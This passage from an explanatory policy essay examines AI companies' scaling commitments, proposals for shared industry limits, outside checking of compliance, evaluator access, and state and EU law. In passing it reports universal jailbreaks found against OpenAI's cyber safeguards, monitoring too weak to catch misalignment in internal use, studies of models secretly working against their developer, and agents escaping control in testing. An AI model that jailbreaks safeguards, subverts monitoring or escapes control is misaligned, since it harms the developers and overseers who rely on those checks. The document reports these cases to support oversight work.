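One participant in the LessWrong discussion reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another said people had made career decisions on that basis. Karnofsky, apparently, replied that there was probably some truth in such claims, but he was surprised that so few details had emerged about who promised what and who made important plans as a result.

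The written policy supports both sides. Anthropic could always amend it, so no close reader could have taken it as permanent. But staff who cited it as proof that the company would stop had no reason to expect the public to treat it as only a statement of current intentions. A commenter argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it no longer wants to pause. Almost no existing scaling commitment would meet that standard, although a long notice period or an outside veto would bring one closer.

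The damage to coordination is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that a rival gains 10 units if it and Anthropic both hold back, loses 20 if it holds back alone, and gains nothing if both race. It holds back only if it believes that Anthropic will do the same with probability p, where:

- 10p > 20(1 − p)
- p > 2/3

A rival would accept the deal if it were 80% sure that Anthropic would keep its word, but would refuse if it were only 60% sure, even though both companies would be better off with the deal. A company that has already dropped one such promise may find it harder to persuade others that it will keep the next.

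Karnofsky answers that waiting would have done more damage. If Anthropic had abandoned its pledge on the day it first had to pause, other companies would have learned that they could drop any commitment once it became inconvenient. He prefers to revise the pledge openly and in advance, with stated reasons. He also thinks the message to regulators is accurate, since companies can't keep the risk low without regulation.

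Changing the pledge early was probably better than changing it at the last moment, but Anthropic could also have kept it and added a narrow exception that required the company to declare publicly that its models were no longer safe. Karnofsky rejects this option because the declaration might alarm nobody, and because staff would have had to follow two incompatible sets of goals. But having to make that admission would have discouraged the company from using the exception. In version 3.0, the corresponding duty to discuss competitors applies only if Anthropic concludes that the industry-wide risk is high. A company in the grey zone can continue without ever reaching that conclusion.

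### Amodei's proposals

If one company's pledge fails because its rivals don't follow, the obvious remedy is to bind the rivals too. In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps: giving evaluators inside AI companies the same kind of access as employees, joint action by democratic governments and industry to control the pace of AI, and coordination with China on safety while keeping export controls. Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and has since begun working with such evaluators. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies, recommended similar steps.

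His November essay sets out five principles for legislation. As Mynavi News reports them, the law would:

- require risk assessments when a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release, and require disclosure of serious incidents
- require testing and audits by the government or an approved third party, with power to block training, internal use or release
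- require companies to admit independent evaluators
- make companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, with the regulator able to extend the wait
- set safety and security standards that rise with a model's capabilities, and let the regulator stop training or deployment if a model doesn't meet them

The last principle has the same if-then form as the pledge Anthropic dropped in February. Anthropic's position is consistent, because it objected only to making that promise alone. Under the proposal, a regulator would decide whether a model met the standard, and no company could rewrite the rule when it became expensive to follow.

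The waiting period shows how much further a company will go when its rivals must go too. Anthropic is testing a voluntary version that lasts 14 days from the end of training and applies only to models that advance the state of the art. Staff may use the new model for safety and security research in the meantime. If a company produced a new generation every four months, or about 122 days:

- Share of each cycle taken by a 14-day wait: 14 ÷ 122 ≈ 11%
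- Share taken by a wait of 60 to 90 days: about 49% to 74%

Older models could still help with research during either wait, so progress would slow by less than these figures suggest. The waits are meant to give people time to study a model before it helps build its successor.

Amodei still opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. His proposals would therefore slow the companies that a law can regulate and rely on diplomacy for the rest.

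### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

OpenAI also wants rules that bind its competitors. In September, its head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability and promised to support state laws until Congress acts (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to cross common limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone" (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

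Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability that a model gives to the piece of text that actually comes next. Suppose that a model reads four tokens and had given them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25:

- Geometric mean: (0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.25)^(1/4) ≈ 0.354
- Perplexity: 1 ÷ 0.354 ≈ 2.8

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a shared limit would be a minimum that no developer's model could go below.

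Perplexity is useful as a limit because it improves fairly smoothly as models grow and doesn't depend on anyone guessing in advance which dangerous task to test. But models' scores are comparable only if the models are tested on the same text, none of them saw it in training, and the text is split up in the same way or the scores are corrected for the difference. Perplexity also captures the effects of the first stage of training much better than those of later stages. Reinforcement learning can make a model far better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still build a more dangerous model, which is a good reason to include the "other measurements" that Pachocki mentions.

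He didn't specify the first limit or a date. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. Eight days later, on the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman set out OpenAI's position in *People must remain in control of the future*. They present this position as a starting point for shared safety standards and argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also argue that commercial competition drives progress and prevents a concentration of power, and that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. Any shared limit would have to hold despite both pressures.

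Shared limits could also benefit the companies that propose them, since a cap would stop rivals from overtaking whoever is ahead when it takes effect. It is unclear whether a law will follow, because President Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development, while the incoming Democratic Congress may seek new safety rules.

A developer doesn't have to wait for a law to write a better competitor clause. It can limit its own exceptions now and promise to join a shared limit as soon as enough others do (the figures and annex are invented):

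> We may weaken a safeguard because of a competitor only if an outside reviewer confirms that the competitor's model offers the same dangerous help with weaker protection, and that most people seeking that help could use it instead. We publish the reviewer's finding and our own estimate of the added risk 30 days before the change. The change lapses after 180 days unless the reviewer confirms the finding again. We may not use this exception to weaken the security of our weights or the controls on the model's own actions. Once four of the five developers named in the annex have signed the shared limit, we do not train any model beyond it until the inspectors named there confirm that the monitoring milestone has been met. If the inspectors find that a signatory has crossed the limit, the others remain bound for 60 days while they seek a remedy.

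No signatory has to stop alone under the shared limit, which answers Anthropic's main objection to its old pledge. The 60 days keep a single violation, or a false rumour of one, from ending the agreement immediately. If the fifth developer refused to sign, it could still train past the limit, so the other four would have to decide beforehand whether they could accept that risk.

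## Checking from outside whether a commitment was kept

Outsiders can check much of a scaling commitment against a company's published record, even without inspectors inside the company. The check has four steps:

1. Find the version of the policy that was in force on the day of the release, training run or other act in question.
2. List what that version required, one duty per line, with the condition that triggers each duty.
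3. Match each duty to published evidence, and note who produced the evidence.
4. Mark each duty as kept, broken or impossible to tell. If a duty's condition never arose, the company kept it, but the evidence has to show that the condition never arose.

Finding the right version of a policy takes care, since Anthropic alone issued five in 2026. A company may also have two policies at once. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's law just before the law took effect. She describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. A company could therefore break its detailed policy and still comply with the one it wrote for the law, so a checker should state which document each verdict concerns.

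The list of duties should leave out actions that a developer says only that it may take. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, the company "may" seek outside tests of its safeguards for models above the High threshold, so releasing such a model without outside tests does not by itself break the commitment.

### GPT-5.3-Codex, duty by duty

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, when its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 was in force. The company rated the model High for cyberattacks as a precaution, so the duties to check are those for High models. OpenAI announced that it was activating the associated safeguards. The evidence in the table comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

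| Duty | Published evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Publish capability tests for each tracked category, and the reasons for release | Results for biology, cyberattacks and self-improvement, with reasons | Kept |
| Have the Safety Advisory Group assess the safeguards | OpenAI reports that the group found them sufficient | Kept, on OpenAI's word |
| Sufficiently minimise the risk of misuse before release | Several layers of protection; testers broke one of them | Impossible to tell |
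| Meet the High standard for security | A general description without test results | Impossible to tell |
| Meet the High standard for safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal use | Monitoring that OpenAI calls inadequate for this purpose | Disputed |

OpenAI published a lot of evidence on misuse, but its framework sets no pass mark, so an outsider cannot tell whether it kept its commitment. Red-teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks against the model that screens conversations about cyberattacks. They found six that worked on every test example and 14 that worked on most of them. The UK's AISI built one in about ten hours, and with up to 200 attempts per request, the jailbreak succeeded on 77.8% of a set of prohibited requests. OpenAI decided, perhaps rightly, that its red-teamers' jailbreaks should not block the release, because the screening model was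 only one of several layers.

### One table cell, two verdicts

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without the required safeguards against misalignment. Nolan (2026) reported the complaint and the company's reply in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

The two sides read one row of a table in OpenAI's framework differently. The safeguards cell requires protections against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of a High model, without further conditions. In the neighbouring cell, the risk of losing control of such a model arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which OpenAI defines as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to cause High-level harm, without human direction.

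If the safeguards cell is read on its own, OpenAI probably broke its commitment. The company was using the model internally, and its system card describes monitoring all staff use of Codex through standard software. The framework doesn't define "large-scale", but company-wide use seems to qualify. OpenAI also conceded that its monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use, because it reviewed the model's actions too late to prevent harm.

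If the condition in the risk cell also applies to the safeguards cell, the duty arises only for a High model with long-range autonomy. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had meant this and had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy in substitute tests and that internal experts had confirmed this. On that reading, the duty never arose, so OpenAI kept its commitment.

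The rest of the framework partly supports OpenAI's reading. The column heading calls the safeguards "risk-specific", and staff are supposed to identify plausible routes to harm before choosing safeguards. The route described in the neighbouring cell is incomplete without long-range autonomy. But Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me", and Gallagher, who presents the Midas Project's findings, reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

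The critics' reading of the text is better, because a reader would look for the conditions of the duty in the safeguards cell. A note published with the model can explain what the company meant, but it cannot add a condition to the version already in force. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

Even on OpenAI's reading of its commitment, the published evidence does not establish that the company kept it. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy, and the results it did have were mixed. The model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which suggested a limit. But it completed 12 of OpenAI's 15 simulated network attacks, and US government testers saw it continue to make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours, which suggested growing autonomy. OpenAI also applied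 a different burden of proof to each question, treating the model as High because it could not rule out the capability, but as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of it. If OpenAI had also asked whether it could rule out autonomy, it would probably have had to provide the safeguards.

A checker should therefore record "broken" on the literal reading and "impossible to tell" on OpenAI's reading. OpenAI could have prevented the dispute with a few more words in the cell, such as "for any High model, whatever its autonomy" or "for any High model unless our tests rule out long-range autonomy".

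After the attack on Hugging Face in July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards. The attack involved a later model, so it cannot settle the dispute about February, but it did involve the danger described in the risk cell.

### Numerical thresholds and missing tests

Numerical thresholds make a breach easier to identify, though companies can still dispute which models a threshold covers. According to Gallagher, xAI's August 2025 framework barred the company from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for programming. Unless the framework contained that exception, xAI broke its commitment.

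Another xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, which met the 50% limit, but its true rate of lying could easily have been above 50%. If such a test had 1,000 questions, sampling error alone would be about three percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.031).

One case involving Google concerned whether a test had taken place at all. Google's framework requires a new evaluation when an update materially improves a model's performance. In February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that a spokesperson first relied on the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro, then added that Google had run further safety tests. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggested to her that Deep Think had been running on the newer model. Google may well have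 tested the model in time, but outsiders cannot tell without dated results.

### Access, independence and the right to publish

Often only the company has the evidence that would settle whether it kept a commitment. Outsiders see the part it chooses to publish in a system card. OpenAI's framework lets the company redact or summarise its disclosures to protect safety or intellectual property. Still, the most damaging evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex came from OpenAI's own card, and admissions that hurt a company deserve more weight than assurances that nobody else can confirm.

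Anthropic's policy provides for external review of its Risk Reports in certain circumstances. The reviewers see a version with few or no redactions and publish their own assessment, so they can disagree with the company publicly, as METR did over the research threshold. But reviewers who mainly assess a written report can spot weak reasoning more easily than they can discover facts the report omits.

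OpenAI has gone further by bringing outside researchers into the company. On 16 November 2026 it announced agreements with four organisations for the first phase of its embedded assessments. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would detect this. Goodfire studies how models work internally and will help monitor and debug training. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.

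The terms in the table come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the announcements, and from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The publisher of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI, but the terms come from the companies involved.

| Means of checking | Access | Independence | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Whatever the company discloses | The company writes it | The company decides |
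| Review under Anthropic's policy | Risk Report with few or no redactions | Anthropic chooses the reviewers, with its trust's approval | Reviewers publish their own assessment |
| Apollo Research | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff, for four months | OpenAI chooses whom the team can interview | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material |
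| Goodfire | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Will publish findings as the work continues |
| METR | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Sets its own priorities within that run | Public reporting planned |
| Transluce | Selected models, alignment tests and approved researchers, for six weeks | Works only with material that OpenAI has approved | May not publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |

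These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. She says only two of the four really seem able to talk to employees. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to interview more people, that the field has no standards for such work yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

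Limits on interviews matter because only a few people may know about a breach. If ten of a company's 1,000 employees know about one and assessors interview 20 employees chosen at random, the chance that they interview none of the ten is about 0.99^20, or 82%. The chance could be higher if the company chooses the 20.

Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

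Apollo can explain how redactions affect its findings, and OpenAI may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. These terms improve on those of the pilot review by METR and Redwood Research in the summer. In that review, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed.

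Access is of little use without enough time. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total. Mother Jones reports that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Apollo's team of six will have four months, but its questions are broader.

Business ties can also weaken an auditor's independence. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but its findings still deserve different weight from those of an auditor with no other business with OpenAI.

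More importantly for a scaling commitment, as Mowshowitz observes, none of the four assessments has the main task of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo's work could still supply some of the missing evidence. It will examine whether models have tried to subvert safeguards during internal use and whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind such attempts, which bears directly on the disputed safeguards cell. A commitment could give an outside body the whole checking task (the figures are invented):

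> Each year, an outside body that has done no other paid work for us in the past two years marks every duty in this commitment as kept, broken or impossible to judge. It chooses whom to interview and may read internal messages about our models. We may redact trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but not a verdict, and the body publishes how the redactions affect its conclusions. If a duty is unclear, the stricter reading applies until we publish an amendment.

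The last sentence borrows from contract law, where courts often interpret an unclear term against the party that wrote it. This rule would have required OpenAI to either provide the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex or amend its framework before releasing the model.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53 made the previously voluntary frameworks a legal duty: large developers of the most capable models must publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025, according to O'Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025), and it took effect in January 2026. The framework must explain how the company sets and assesses its capability thresholds, but the law sets no thresholds of its own. A company can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

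Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that this was a very low floor, since a company need only adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it. These requirements still matter in disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework and separately forbids misleading statements about whether it has done so, except for statements made reasonably and in good faith. OpenAI could therefore have a defence for claiming that it complied, even if a court decided that it had not followed the framework.

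New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same approach. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The act's voluntary code of practice gives companies a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to write a framework and follow it.

| Law | Requires a framework? | Requires the company to follow it? | Sets particular capability thresholds? | Who can penalise |
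|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No | State attorney general: up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | No | State attorney general: up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Yes, for signatories of the code's safety chapter | Yes, for the same signatories | No; signatories define their own risk tiers | European Commission: up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaches of the Act |

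The European penalties are far larger than California's. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine would be $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million. A company that expected to lose more than $1 million by delaying a model might decide to release it and pay California's fine, although a public finding against the company could cost it more than the fine.

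Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028, but an audit can only be as demanding as the document it covers. Gallagher thinks Anthropic designed its Frontier Compliance Framework to be easy to satisfy, so she expects that an auditor would probably find the company in compliance. She points to financial auditing as an alternative, where an independent board writes the accounting standards under a federal regulator's oversight. She also presents the view of the analyst Dean Ball, who regards SB 53's lack of fixed standards as arguably a strength because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define them. An expert board could revise its standards faster than a legislature, but it would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

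Congress may move these duties to the federal level. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, as a national version of the approach in California and New York, including public frameworks and reports on risks from internal use. The White House accord of September 2026, by contrast, is voluntary. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised in the accord to allow independent assessments of its safety controls, and it presents its embedded assessments as partly fulfilling that promise.

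### Enforcement by December 2026

California appears not to have announced any penalty under SB 53. When Nolan asked about the complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports that the Midas Project has since argued that xAI, now called SpaceXAI, may also have broken California law by failing to publish required transparency information.

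On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, in the state's largest case so far. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites older laws, the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a role in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law also covers business practices that break other laws.

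Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its protections were insufficient. The complaint also cites OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In a statement to the Associated Press, quoted in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI objected that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

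IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2). A court could also count violations another way, such as one for each misleading statement. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates, and either could cost the company far more than the penalties.

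Four advocacy groups had filed a broader suit four days earlier. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business as defendants. Private plaintiffs under that law generally have to show they lost money or property, and they can't collect civil penalties, so the groups are seeking court orders instead.

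Neither case has produced a ruling on whether a developer broke its commitments. If California wins on its claim about misleading statements, companies could face liability for public safety assurances, even those no AI law required. That would make voluntary promises more expensive to break, but it would also give companies a reason to promise less.
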